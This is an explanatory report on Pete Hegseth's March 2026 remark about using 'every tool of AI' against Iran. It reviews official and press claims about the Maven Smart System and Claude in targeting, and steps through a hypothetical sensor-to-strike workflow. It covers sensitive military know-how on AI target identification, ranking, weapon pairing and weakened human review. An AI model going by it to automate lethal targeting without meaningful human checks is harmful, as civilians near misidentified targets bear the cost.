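# Pete Hegseth's "every tool of AI" remark and the US military's use of AI in the 2026 Iran war

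## What did Hegseth say, and where did the war stand?

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East, ran the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, under Admiral Brad Cooper. On 13 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters at the Pentagon that US forces were employing "every tool of AI" against Iran, along with several other kinds of tools. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, keeps most of what it knows about AI in the war secret, so the exact wording of its few public statements matters more than official wording usually does.

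### The briefing of 13 March

Hegseth spoke first that morning, followed by General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer. Most of Hegseth's prepared statement was about Iranian losses and television headlines he disliked. Towards the end, he announced that the day would bring "the highest volume of strikes" so far, and added that quantity "has a quality of its own". "Every tool of AI, of cyber, of space, EW, counter UAS, you name it," he then said, "we're employing it, blinding, confusing and deceiving our enemy."

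That is the wording in the official transcript, the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Rev's *Pentagon Press Briefing for 3/13/26* (2026), a commercial transcript of the same event, has the same words but ends the sentence after "employing it". Hegseth named no system or company and gave no example. He moved straight on to talk about the justice of the American cause and the objectives of the war.

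AI did not come up again. Caine gave much of his time to Army and Marine artillery, describing crews who program a launcher and then throw three switches to fire a rocket. About a dozen reporters then asked about the Strait of Hormuz (the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, which Iran was closing to shipping), Iran's enriched uranium, American casualties, the munitions in use, and China. One asked about the strike on a girls' school in Minab. Nobody asked which AI tools Hegseth meant. *Iran’s defense industrial base is ‘functionally defeated’* (2026), in the specialist outlet Defense One, opened instead with Hegseth's claims about Iranian arms production and with the crash of an American tanker aircraft over Iraq the day before.

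Hegseth said the American and Israeli air forces had together struck over 15,000 targets, or "well over 1,000 a day". Caine said the American campaign had struck over 6,000. If both men counted the same way, Israel struck roughly 9,000, or three in five. Neither man defined a target, which could be a whole factory or one launcher, so the totals are a better guide to how busy the air forces were than to how much they destroyed.

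Hegseth had already promised the "most intense day of strikes" on 10 March, according to *Hegseth Says U.S. Attacks Intensify Under Epic Fury, While Iranian Responses Slow* (Lopez, 2026), an article from the Pentagon's own news service. On 13 March he put the increase over the previous largest day at almost 20 percent. He also said that Iranian missile fire had fallen by 90 percent and attacks by one-way drones, which explode on hitting their target, by 95 percent. Caine was more guarded and told the same audience that Iran could still harm friendly forces and commercial shipping.

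In his opening statement Hegseth also promised "no quarter, no mercy for our enemies". The law of war forbids denying quarter, and the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid even declaring that none will be given. The ban exists because people who have surrendered or lie wounded are no longer fighting, and because enemies who expect to be killed anyway have no reason to surrender.

### The war before and after the remark

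American operations had begun at 1:15 a.m. Washington time on 28 February. *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the early strikes hit command posts of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (a force separate from the regular army that protects Iran's ruling system), air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and airfields. The opening attacks killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader since 1989. His son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states that host them, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz.

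On 2 March, Hegseth promised to destroy Iran's missile threat and its navy and ruled out nation-building, according to an official account of his briefing, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. By 13 March his aims were to defeat Iran's missiles, their launchers and the industry behind them, defeat its navy, and deny it a nuclear weapon. Lopez (2026) gave much the same list on 1 April in *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury*. President Donald Trump had asked for much more, writing on 6 March that he would accept no deal short of unconditional surrender.

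An air force can find and hit missiles, factories and ships, but the nuclear aim is harder to reduce to a list of targets. At the 13 March briefing, Michael Gordon of the Wall Street Journal put Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440 kilograms, in at least two places, and asked whether the mission could succeed without taking physical control of it. Hegseth answered that he had a range of options, including Iran giving the material up. His list of war aims did not include reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which became a central American goal later in the year.

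The heaviest fighting lasted less than six weeks. On 7 April (8 April in Tehran), the two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire, barely an hour before a deadline Trump had set, according to Vanguard's *Iran’s defense-industrial base completely destroyed* (2026). Iran was to reopen the strait temporarily. Talks in Islamabad then failed, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Three days later, Hegseth said the blockade would last as long as it took, according to CNN's transcript *Pentagon Gives First Briefing Since U.S. Blockade of Iran's Ports* (2026). On 21 April, Trump extended the ceasefire with no end date and left the blockade in place.

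The truce was never firm, and in June the two sides attacked each other on consecutive nights. In *Tehran Claims Hormuz Closure After US And Iran Exchange Strikes*, Raufoglu judged this one of the most serious escalations since April. Within days, on 17 June, Trump signed a written agreement, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). It called on Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and allowed it to sell oil freely again. The blockade ended the next day, and the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a final settlement.

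They did not get that far. Before the end of June, an attack on a commercial vessel led to American strikes on the Iranian coast, followed by another agreement to stop, which D'Urso (2026) described on 29 June in *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes*. That agreement had also failed by 8 July, when Turse (2026) published *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles*. According to Raufoglu's *US Launches Fresh Strikes On Iran After Tehran Closes Strait Of Hormuz*, American forces struck again early on 12 July, after Iran declared the strait closed and hit a Cyprus-flagged ship. The blockade resumed on 14 July. When the 60 days ran out in mid-August, Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026) noted that the truce had actually held for little more than a week.

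At the start of December there was neither a settlement nor a return to mass bombing. Trump said on 1 December that the United States no longer needed an agreement, while Iranian officials spoke of plans to force an end to the blockade, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). At the Reagan National Defense Forum, Trump said that Washington could wait or take further action but did not say what he was waiting for, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump* reported. On 4 December Iran's top security official called his country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to that day's *Live Updates* from CBS News. CENTCOM figures in the same report showed that the blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels and that US forces had destroyed two mine-laying sea drones within a week. On 7 December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described continuing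 exchanges of strikes, well below the intensity of the first weeks.

Hegseth's remark therefore applies to the bombing campaign in March. It isn't evidence of how the military has used AI in the blockade, the escorts or the occasional strikes since July, which are different kinds of work and may require different tools.

### The five things on the list

Hegseth's list mixes methods, places and tasks. Cyber operations break into computer networks to spy on them, disrupt them or damage what they control. Space, in a war like this one, mostly means satellites, which photograph the ground, detect the heat of missile launches, carry communications and provide navigation signals for aircraft and weapons. A military may also try to stop an enemy from using satellites. EW is electronic warfare, which covers jamming, deceiving or exploiting the enemy's radar, radio and navigation signals. For example,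 a jammer may drown out a radar's signal with noise or feed it false echoes so that its operators see aircraft that aren't there.

Counter-UAS is defence against drones, which the military calls unmanned aircraft systems. The defender has to notice a small, often low-flying object, tell it apart from a bird or a friendly aircraft, and then jam it or shoot it down. Drone defence was a pressing matter in March. Caine said that most injuries to American service members had come from one-way attack strikes.

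AI differs from the other four items because it is a way of building software and can be part of any of them. A program that classifies radar signals, for example, is both electronic warfare and AI. The term covers many things, and the two that matter most for the war in Iran work differently enough that a true statement about one may be false of the other.

Computer vision is AI that finds and labels objects in images and video. Developers train a model on many pictures in which people have marked the objects of interest, adjusting it until its marks match the human ones. Given a new frame from a drone, the model draws a box around part of the picture and adds a label and a confidence score, such as "truck" and 0.87. A typical detector can only choose among the labels in its training. This limits it but also makes it testable, because developers can run it on pictures whose contents they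 know and count the trucks it missed and the sheds it mislabeled as trucks. Those counts are a good guide to performance in the field only to the extent that the new pictures resemble the test pictures.

Generative AI produces text or other content on request. In this report it mostly means large language models, the kind of model behind Claude, ChatGPT and Grok. Such a model is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its output is open-ended, so an analyst can ask it to summarise forty intelligence reports, point out where they conflict, or rank a set of sites by importance and give reasons. Open-ended output is also harder to check, because two different summaries of the same reports may both be acceptable, a wrong summary may read as smoothly as a right one, and many military questions have no known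 correct answer to compare against.

Either kind of model can work inside a decision-support system, which is software that gathers information and proposes options but leaves the decision to a person. In an air campaign, such a system may produce a target list, the set of places, objects or people that someone has proposed or approved for attack. Target ranking puts that list in order of priority, which is a separate job from compiling it. Software that spots a missile launcher in a satellite picture helps compile a list without ranking it, and a language model could rank a list that human analysts compiled themselves. Whether software or people do these jobs, human review is a further step, in which a person checks a proposed target before anyone approves a strike.

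### The "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, seven weeks before the war, Hegseth ordered his department to speed up its adoption of AI and become an "AI-first" fighting force. He set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader accountable for its progress. One of them, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without instructions at each one. The agents were to be used for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, was to give staff across the department access to commercial language models.

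Hegseth also wanted the department to be using the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he wanted contracts that would let it use AI for any lawful purpose. He considered moving too slowly a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, by which he meant AI that does not quite do what its users intend.

The memorandum is evidence of what Hegseth wanted, but only weak evidence of what AI CENTCOM was using nine weeks later. Large departments do not re-equip themselves that quickly, so any AI that mattered in the first days of the bombing must have been in place, or nearly so, before he signed. The strategy is still relevant to interpreting his remark, because using AI wherever possible was already his policy. He had staked a good deal on it, which gave him a reason to tell the public that his forces were carrying it out.

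### What the words commit him to

Read plainly, Hegseth's remark contains one substantive claim, that US forces were using AI in the campaign against Iran in mid-March 2026. He said this on the record as head of the department, which gives it some weight when so much other information comes from unnamed officials. There is little reason to take "every" literally, since the department's AI tools presumably include software for payroll and spare parts, and "you name it" is a loose, conversational phrase.

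It is less clear what the AI was for. Hegseth described the effect as "blinding, confusing and deceiving", which fits jamming and network attacks well but hardly fits choosing targets. But he had just been speaking about the number of strikes, and a listener could reasonably take AI to be part of the reason there were so many. His remark would be equally true if AI had only sorted radar signals or if a language model had ranked every target.

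When Hegseth talked about targeting that morning, he credited intelligence. He said pilots were "picking targets as they choose" as the intelligence improved. In answer to a question, he described a feedback loop in which refining the targets "exponentially increases what we can hit". AI may well have been part of that loop, but he didn't say so. He also didn't say who checked the output of any AI tool or how often it was wrong.

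The Washington Free Beacon soon published a stronger version of the remark. Its article, *Iran’s ‘Entire Ballistic Missile Production Capacity’ Destroyed in Operation Epic Fury*, reported that the United States had relied heavily on advanced technologies, with growing use of AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, and that this had enabled the military to "defeat the missiles, missile launcher, and defense industrial base", according to Hegseth. In the transcript, Hegseth says those words a few sentences after the remark about AI, while listing the war's aims.

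## How did officials and the press describe AI's part in the war?

By the time Hegseth spoke on 13 March, CENTCOM had twice confirmed that American forces were using AI against Iran. Both times it described software that sorts information for people, who then decide what to attack. Newspapers, relying largely on unnamed sources, had reported a larger role for AI that included proposing and ranking targets. Later writers often repeated these claims without saying where they came from.

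### What officials said under their own names

Captain Timothy Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, gave the first detailed statement in Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), which appeared on 5 March. By then, American forces had struck more than 2,000 targets. Hawkins said that AI screened incoming data first so that human analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. He said it also helped to organise information and generated what he called points of interest. *War Games* (Manson, 2026), a reprint of the whole story, reports that he added that the tools do not replace leaders "or make targeting decisions". He declined to name the tools or their suppliers.

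Hawkins did not say what counts as a point of interest. It might be a truck that was not there the day before, or a building that analysts later propose as a target. Software that picks out such points has some influence on what the military bombs, even if people make every decision as he described, because analysts are less likely to look elsewhere.

Admiral Cooper followed with a video on 11 March. He said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" that "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", according to Al Jazeera's *US military confirms use of advanced AI tools in war against Iran* (2026). He promised that people would "always make final decisions" about whether and when to fire, but said that AI could "turn processes that used to take hours, and sometimes even days, into seconds". WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*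 also carried the remark about speed.

Cooper did not say which processes he meant. His description could cover both searching drone video for a particular kind of launcher and drawing up a plan of attack. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he said he had met teams "employing AI every single day" and that humans were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). This assurance is looser than the one in March, because a person can be in the loop without making the final decision.

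Two other officials were more specific. One was Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who spoke on 12 March at a conference held by Palantir, the American data-analysis company. Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for combining intelligence and managing targets. Stanley described how a commander can identify a target and act on it within that one program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) presents his remarks as describing Maven's use in Iran, but its quotations from him do not mention Iran.

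The other was Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command. In May he told senators that during the war AI "bots" had converted top secret intelligence to the lower classification of secret within seconds, which made it easier to share with drone operators. His testimony appears in Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). This clerical job is the most specific task that any of these four men tied to the Iran war.

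### What the newspapers reported

The Wall Street Journal reported early on that CENTCOM used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Angelo (2026) cited the Journal on 3 March in *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, and Olson (2026) quoted its report the next day in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* The Guardian wrote on 3 March only that the military "reportedly" used the model, in a story that another site reposted as *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*. The claim spread through several outlets in the first days without several independent confirmations.

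For the rest, the Guardian relied on people who study military AI from outside. One was Prerana Joshi of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Her comments, which RUSI republished in *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026), were about how armed forces in general use AI in logistics, training, maintenance and decision-making. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Guardian also reported that Palantir's software recommends weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. David Leslie, one of the academics the Guardian quoted, had watched demonstrations of military AI systems. That kind of knowledge is good evidence of what such software can do, but weak evidence of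 how CENTCOM used it in the first three days of the war.

Three people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that it was helping with real-time targeting and target prioritisation in Iran, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Two of them said that Claude, paired with Maven, was in daily use across most of the military. According to The Decoder's summary of the same story, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. These details don't show how many of the suggestions officers accepted, or whether Claude or another part of Maven did the ranking.

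Bloomberg's Katrina Manson cited both Hawkins and an unspecified number of unnamed people familiar with the operations. The unnamed people told her that the military was using Maven, that Claude was among the language models on it, and that Claude had become central to the campaign. This agrees with the Post's reporting, but the two outlets may have relied on the same people. The specific tasks in Manson's story come from Hawkins. Anthropic declined to comment, and Manson found no indication of whether AI had played a role in the strike on the school in Minab.

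About a week into the war, the Wall Street Journal published the longest list of tasks. AI was helping to gather intelligence, pick targets, plan bombing missions, assess the damage and manage supplies from ammunition to spare parts, according to the opening lines in GigaLaw's *AI Tools Playing Important Role in U.S., Israeli Attacks on Iran*. The people whom The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support* names as the paper's sources were mostly some distance from the American campaign:

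- Yishai Kohn, an Israeli colonel, spoke about missions that never happened because nobody had time to assess the intelligence.
- Pierre Vandier, a French admiral at NATO, spoke about tracking Russian oil tankers.
- Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who once oversaw Project Maven, the forerunner of the present system, spoke about the Pentagon's slow conversion to software.
- Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University who had served in the Navy, spoke about an Army exercise and the danger of leaving decisions to AI.

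Military leaders also told the Journal that AI could in general cut the planning of a mission from weeks to days, but they did not tie the claim to a particular raid. American officers who had worked in intelligence told the newspaper that human analysts can examine at most 4 percent of the material the military typically collects. If that is right, it would explain why these accounts, including CENTCOM's, so consistently mention sorting intelligence.

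The accounts disagree more about targets. Hawkins spoke of points of interest, the Post's sources described AI suggesting and ranking targets, and the Journal described AI helping to pick them. These may be descriptions of one process by people who were more or less closely involved in it, and suggesting a target is not the same as deciding to strike it. The sources also had different reasons to talk. CENTCOM was facing questions about civilian deaths, so it had good reason to stress human control. The Trump administration had just barred Anthropic from government work, so anyone in the military who wanted to keep Claude had reason to stress how much the campaign depended on it.

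### How the claims grew

Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, told the Guardian that AI makes recommendations about targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought". The Guardian's headline applied this comparison to bombing, and the headline on Angelo's article applied it to how fast bombs can drop. Jones was describing only the recommendations, and aircraft still take as long as before to reach their targets.

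The claim about choosing targets also grew. The Post's sources said Maven suggested targets. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) credited Claude, one model inside Maven, rather than the whole system, with "recommending what should be hit and with what weapon". By May, Klare was writing that AI had played "a major role in selecting targets". He cited unnamed senior officials, Stanley's talk at the Palantir conference and Cooper's line about sifting data. Neither the talk nor Cooper's line shows that AI selected a target in Iran. Klare added that officers supposedly review every target.

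Specialists gave a less uniform account. According to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, Maven hosts many tools with different levels of automation, for jobs ranging from tracking objects to estimating collateral damage. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes the production of strikes on Iran as an industrial process "run by humans" at CENTCOM's headquarters in Tampa.

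According to Probasco, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Palantir's software in its Scarlet Dragon exercises to match its own best targeting performance in Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Ynet's *The first AI war?* says the same task required just 20 people "in the current operation in Iran", but Probasco's figure comes from the exercises. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* treats Cooper's remark about hours becoming seconds as apparent confirmation that the military had reached a benchmark of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Cooper didn't mention the benchmark or any number of decisions in that remark.

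The Post had also written that the military "leveraged" its most advanced AI to strike 1,000 targets on the first day. Hvylya's *1,000 Targets in 24 Hours* retold this as "a pace made possible by" AI. In November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) described the opening bombardment as "made possible through the Maven Smart System". Jones had said something similar to Angelo on 3 March: strikes of this kind would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. He gave this as his opinion, based on the speed and volume of the bombing, but the claim was repeated without that qualification.

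### "The first AI war"

In a second Bloomberg article, quoted in Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare* (2026), Manson carefully wrote that the strikes marked the large-scale arrival of "a new era of warfare assisted by artificial intelligence". Ynet put "the first AI war" in a headline with a question mark, while GZERO Media called the conflict "the first artificial intelligence war" outright.

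On 26 March the American broadcaster NPR wrote of "America's first AI-fueled war". *The Threshold Has Been Crossed*, a web page in the style of an intelligence assessment, quotes the phrase as confirmation and concludes with "high confidence" that AI systems are "actively participating in targeting decisions". Hawkins had told Bloomberg three weeks earlier that AI tools do not make such decisions, and a journalist's description of the war is not evidence that they do.

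The phrase is hard to defend historically. Shanahan oversaw Project Maven in Iraq almost a decade ago, Israel used AI to identify targets in Gaza, and both Russia and Ukraine fly drones with some autonomy. A narrower claim has better support. The Decoder, summarising the Guardian and the Post, described the campaign as the first in which the US military used advanced generative AI in combat on a large scale, although the evidence for the scale comes mainly from unnamed people. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called the Pentagon "a giant office building" and told GZERO Media that most military AI serves maintenance, logistics and the movement of supplies.

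### Iran's description

Iranian state media made the strongest claims about AI's role. In September, Press TV's *How US-Israeli war machine used AI and flawed intelligence* (2026) described American and Israeli targeting as "AI-driven" and blamed outdated intelligence and inadequate human oversight for attacks on schools, hospitals and other civilian sites.

At a UN Security Council meeting on new technology and war on 24 November, Ambassador Gholamhossein Darzi, the acting head of Iran's UN mission, said that US forces had used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. He said they had used Maven and Claude to analyse intelligence, identify and prioritise targets and provide coordinates, according to CBS News' *Tehran denounces U.S. use of AI*. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the same meeting that "killer robots must have no place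 in our future", according to Global Issues' *Can conflict resolution keep pace as AI and drones reshape war?* (2026).

Darzi's account adds little independent evidence. His list of tasks closely follows the Post's story of early March, and his figures resemble those in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, which gives nearly 2,000 targets and more than 2,000 munitions for the first 100 hours. The Examiner counted everything American warplanes hit, but Darzi attributed the whole total to AI. International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026) noted the next day that nobody had independently verified his specific allegations. A summary in Ya Libnan's *Tehran denounces U.S. for using AI in strikes* (2026) said he claimed that AI helped to "carry out some 2,000 attacks", a larger role than analysis and providing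 coordinates.

Darzi told the council that "neither advanced technology nor the involvement of private companies" could shield the United States or Israel from accountability, and he called for individuals to face criminal charges. That argument depends on humans having made the decisions, so it would not have helped Darzi to claim that a machine had chosen the targets by itself. He also demanded full compensation, according to Kommersant's *Иран обвинил США и Израиль в применении ИИ для ударов по стране* (2026), and an international oversight mechanism, according to Haberler's *İran, ABD'nin savaşta yapay zeka kullandığını belirterek BM'den denetim istedi* (2026). Press TV's *Iran warns against weaponization of AI* (2026) led with his demand that technology serve only peaceful purposes, although Iran has its own Shahed attack drones.

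### The basis of the main claims

A claim on the record has a named person behind it, who may still be wrong or have an interest in the matter.

| Claim | Basis | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools screened and organised data for US forces | On the record | Hawkins, 5 March; Cooper, 11 March |
| People make the final decisions on strikes | On the record | Cooper, 11 March |
| AI converted top secret intelligence to secret | On the record | Conley, May |
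| US forces used Maven, with Claude inside it, against Iran | Unnamed sources | Washington Post; Manson |
| Maven suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them | Unnamed sources | Washington Post |
| The strikes would have been almost impossible without AI | Inferred | Jones, from their speed and volume |
| Twenty people did targeting work that took 2,000 in Iraq | Inferred | Ynet, apparently from an Army exercise |
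| AI was behind 2,000 strikes in 96 hours | On the record from Iran, but apparently inferred from press reports | Darzi, 24 November |

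## How does the Maven Smart System take a target from sensor data to a strike?

The Maven Smart System puts the stages of a strike into one program. AI models mark possible targets in images, the software lists them and suggests which unit could attack, and people check, choose and approve along the way. Most public knowledge about it comes from demonstrations and from people who built or bought the system. These builders and buyers are well placed to know how it works, but they have more reason to discuss its strengths than its mistakes.

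### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee on 14 May that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days looking for small anomalies that might signal a threat. Computer vision was meant to go through the video first and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

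Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was the project's founding director, also wanted a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it. He hoped Google would build this "kind of Google Earth for war", Manson told the Carnegie Endowment in an interview about her book on the project. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its military work, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Manson said Google chose not to renew its contract, which she distinguished from dropping out.

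Cukor then pitched his idea to Palantir, and it became the Maven Smart System. He had already helped bring the company's data software to American forces in Afghanistan in 2011. According to Lawfare, that software gained 250 users within eight weeks and, by combining records from different sources, once showed that US forces had raided the same location at least 20 times.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to the corps' targeting. Stanley explained what had changed in a talk at Palantir's conference on 12 March 2026, which Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* transcribes from the company's video. He showed a picture of an operations centre during one of the corps' exercises, full of whiteboards, static pictures and PowerPoint slides. The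 project had fielded good detection models, but people then processed each detection slowly by hand. "The real issue is workflow," he said. On this account, the main advance was connecting the steps of targeting, and better AI was only part of it.

"Maven" is still the name of the wider government programme, which includes the AI models that recognise targets. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that displays those models' detections alongside many other kinds of data and lets people act on them. Klare treats "Maven Smart System" as a new name for Maven, which is a common shortcut, but different organisations have been responsible for the models and the platform. When the Pentagon split the programme in 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, took on the computer-vision models. Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and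 AI Office, paid for the Maven Smart System licences and managed the platform's text-based functions. A truck could therefore be mislabelled because of an error in a model the NGA supplied, even if Palantir's software and any language model worked correctly.

On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, weapons and commanders across all the services.) Feinberg also moved the NGA's responsibilities for the system to Stanley's office.

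Feinberg wrote in the memo that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). American forces were already using the system in a war by then. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the change was a way of telling the services to take care of training and maintenance, which had lagged because Maven lacked that status. She also thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and wondered whether the new status would stifle it.

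### One target, step by step

In this hypothetical example, a truck carrying a missile launcher leaves a shed and stops beside a road. The steps below follow CSIS's description and Stanley's demonstration. The errors are ones that this kind of software makes possible, not reports of what went wrong in Iran.

The truck first has to appear in the data. Manson reported that CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. The system can take in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Many of the machines that collect this material use their own formats, so the software converts it and places it on a shared map. People decide which sources to connect and which layers to show. Cukor estimated that before such software existed, people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and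 3 percent analysing it.

Combining sources creates new errors. If two sensors disagree slightly about time or position, the software may show one truck as two, or pair a picture of the truck with a radio signal from another vehicle. A map layer that is three years old can look much like one from this morning. Some information never reaches the system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two other military tasks, planning air missions and resupplying artillery, and found that much of the data they require sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, which a shared system can't access.

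A computer-vision model then searches the drone video and puts a yellow box around the truck. This saves an analyst from watching hours of empty road, but the model may miss the launcher or mark something harmless. A miss is hard to catch because nothing on the screen marks it. False alarms are easier to see, but they can far outnumber correct detections when the object is rare. As an invented example, suppose cameras record 10,000 trucks in a day, and ten of them carry launchers. A model that finds nine of the ten and wrongly marks only 1 percent of the other trucks will draw about 109 boxes, of which about 100 are wrong.

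An analyst therefore has to confirm or reject the model's label. The analyst can look at the picture and compare it with what other sensors recorded at the same place. CSIS says the software makes this quick, and concludes that it can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. But CSIS gives no error rates to support this, and a quick check is also easy to do carelessly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a particular risk when most recent labels have been right. Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House told The National that approving targets could become "a mere formality" for this reason, as Klare reports.

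Even a careful analyst has established only what the object is, and an accurate label such as "building" could apply to a barracks, a clinic or an empty warehouse. Whether the military may attack the object depends on who is using it, for what purpose, and who is nearby.

If the truck still looks like a target, a user moves it onto a managed list. "Left click, right click, left click," Stanley said as he showed this step. According to Flecto's notes on the video, the list appeared as a board with four columns: deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete. Planners prepare deliberate targets in advance, while dynamic targets, like the truck, come up during operations. The software adds the detection to the list and tracks its progress, but people decide whether it belongs there. In the older process, Stanley said, staff moved detections by hand between "eight or nine systems".

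Less copying by hand should mean fewer mistyped coordinates. But the software will pass on a wrong label as easily as a correct one, and each later user may assume that someone has already checked it. The truck may also drive away while its recorded location stays the same.

Next, the software recommends what to attack the truck with. The tool in Stanley's demonstration compared available units by weapon suitability, fuel, munitions and travel time to the target. Its top recommendation was a unit called STRYKER1, 4 minutes and 23 seconds away. Users could change the criteria, which could change the recommendation.

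One simple method is to score each aircraft on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. Suppose aircraft A scores 0.9 for time and 0.3 for fuel, and aircraft B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If time counts for 80 percent and fuel for 20 percent, A scores higher, 0.78 to 0.58. If they count equally, B scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Palantir's method may be more complicated, but any such comparison depends on the priorities someone has set in the software. It can also go wrong if a fuel figure is old or if nobody has entered that there are civilians near the road.

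This comparison ranks aircraft and other units. Ranking the targets is a separate task, and a system could do either one alone.

A person then chooses an option and approves the strike. CSIS found that in the public demonstrations, the user can order the attack from the same screen. *Special Report*, Rozouvan's article for the defence publisher Janes, draws on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. It reports that once an operator approves a target, parts of Palantir's platform can connect sensor to weapon without further human steps. In trials, soldiers on the ground approved targets and passed on the information by phone or tablet. This is evidence of what Palantir's software can do, but it doesn't show how CENTCOM has set up its own version. When the weapon is on a crewed aircraft, the crew also has to carry out the attack.

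The person who approves the strike may see little of the uncertainty behind it. The analyst may have been only fairly sure that the truck carried a launcher, but the truck is now an entry on a board with an aircraft listed beside it. Families may also have stopped next to the truck since the last picture was taken. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that using Maven to suggest targets for people to review is fundamentally different from "doing targeting off of it". The official said that Maven's new status could in theory allow it to move towards the second use.

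Finally, sensors record the result. According to Flecto's notes, a display in the demonstration read "Destroyed >95%" and showed no collateral damage, the military's term for harm to civilians and civilian property. The notes don't explain whether the 95 percent measured the damage or the software's confidence in it. People still have to interpret the pictures, which may show only smoke. A burnt decoy can look like a burnt launcher, and an overhead camera can't count the people inside a building. Mistaking a working launcher for a destroyed one takes it off the target list, while the opposite mistake sends another crew to risk their lives bombing a wreck. Klare writes that the system can use damage reports to produce new target lists within minutes. If so, a mistake about one strike can quickly affect the choice of the next.

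### What language models add

The steps so far could work without a language model. Computer vision can find the truck, an ordinary database can hold the list, and a formula can compare the aircraft. Language models make it easier to ask questions about this material and combine it with written intelligence.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, described two such uses to Manson, whom CSIS cites. One is to help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, which are alternative plans for a commander to choose from. The other is to look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer-vision models. A Pentagon spokesperson similarly told Breaking Defense that Maven can go through large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

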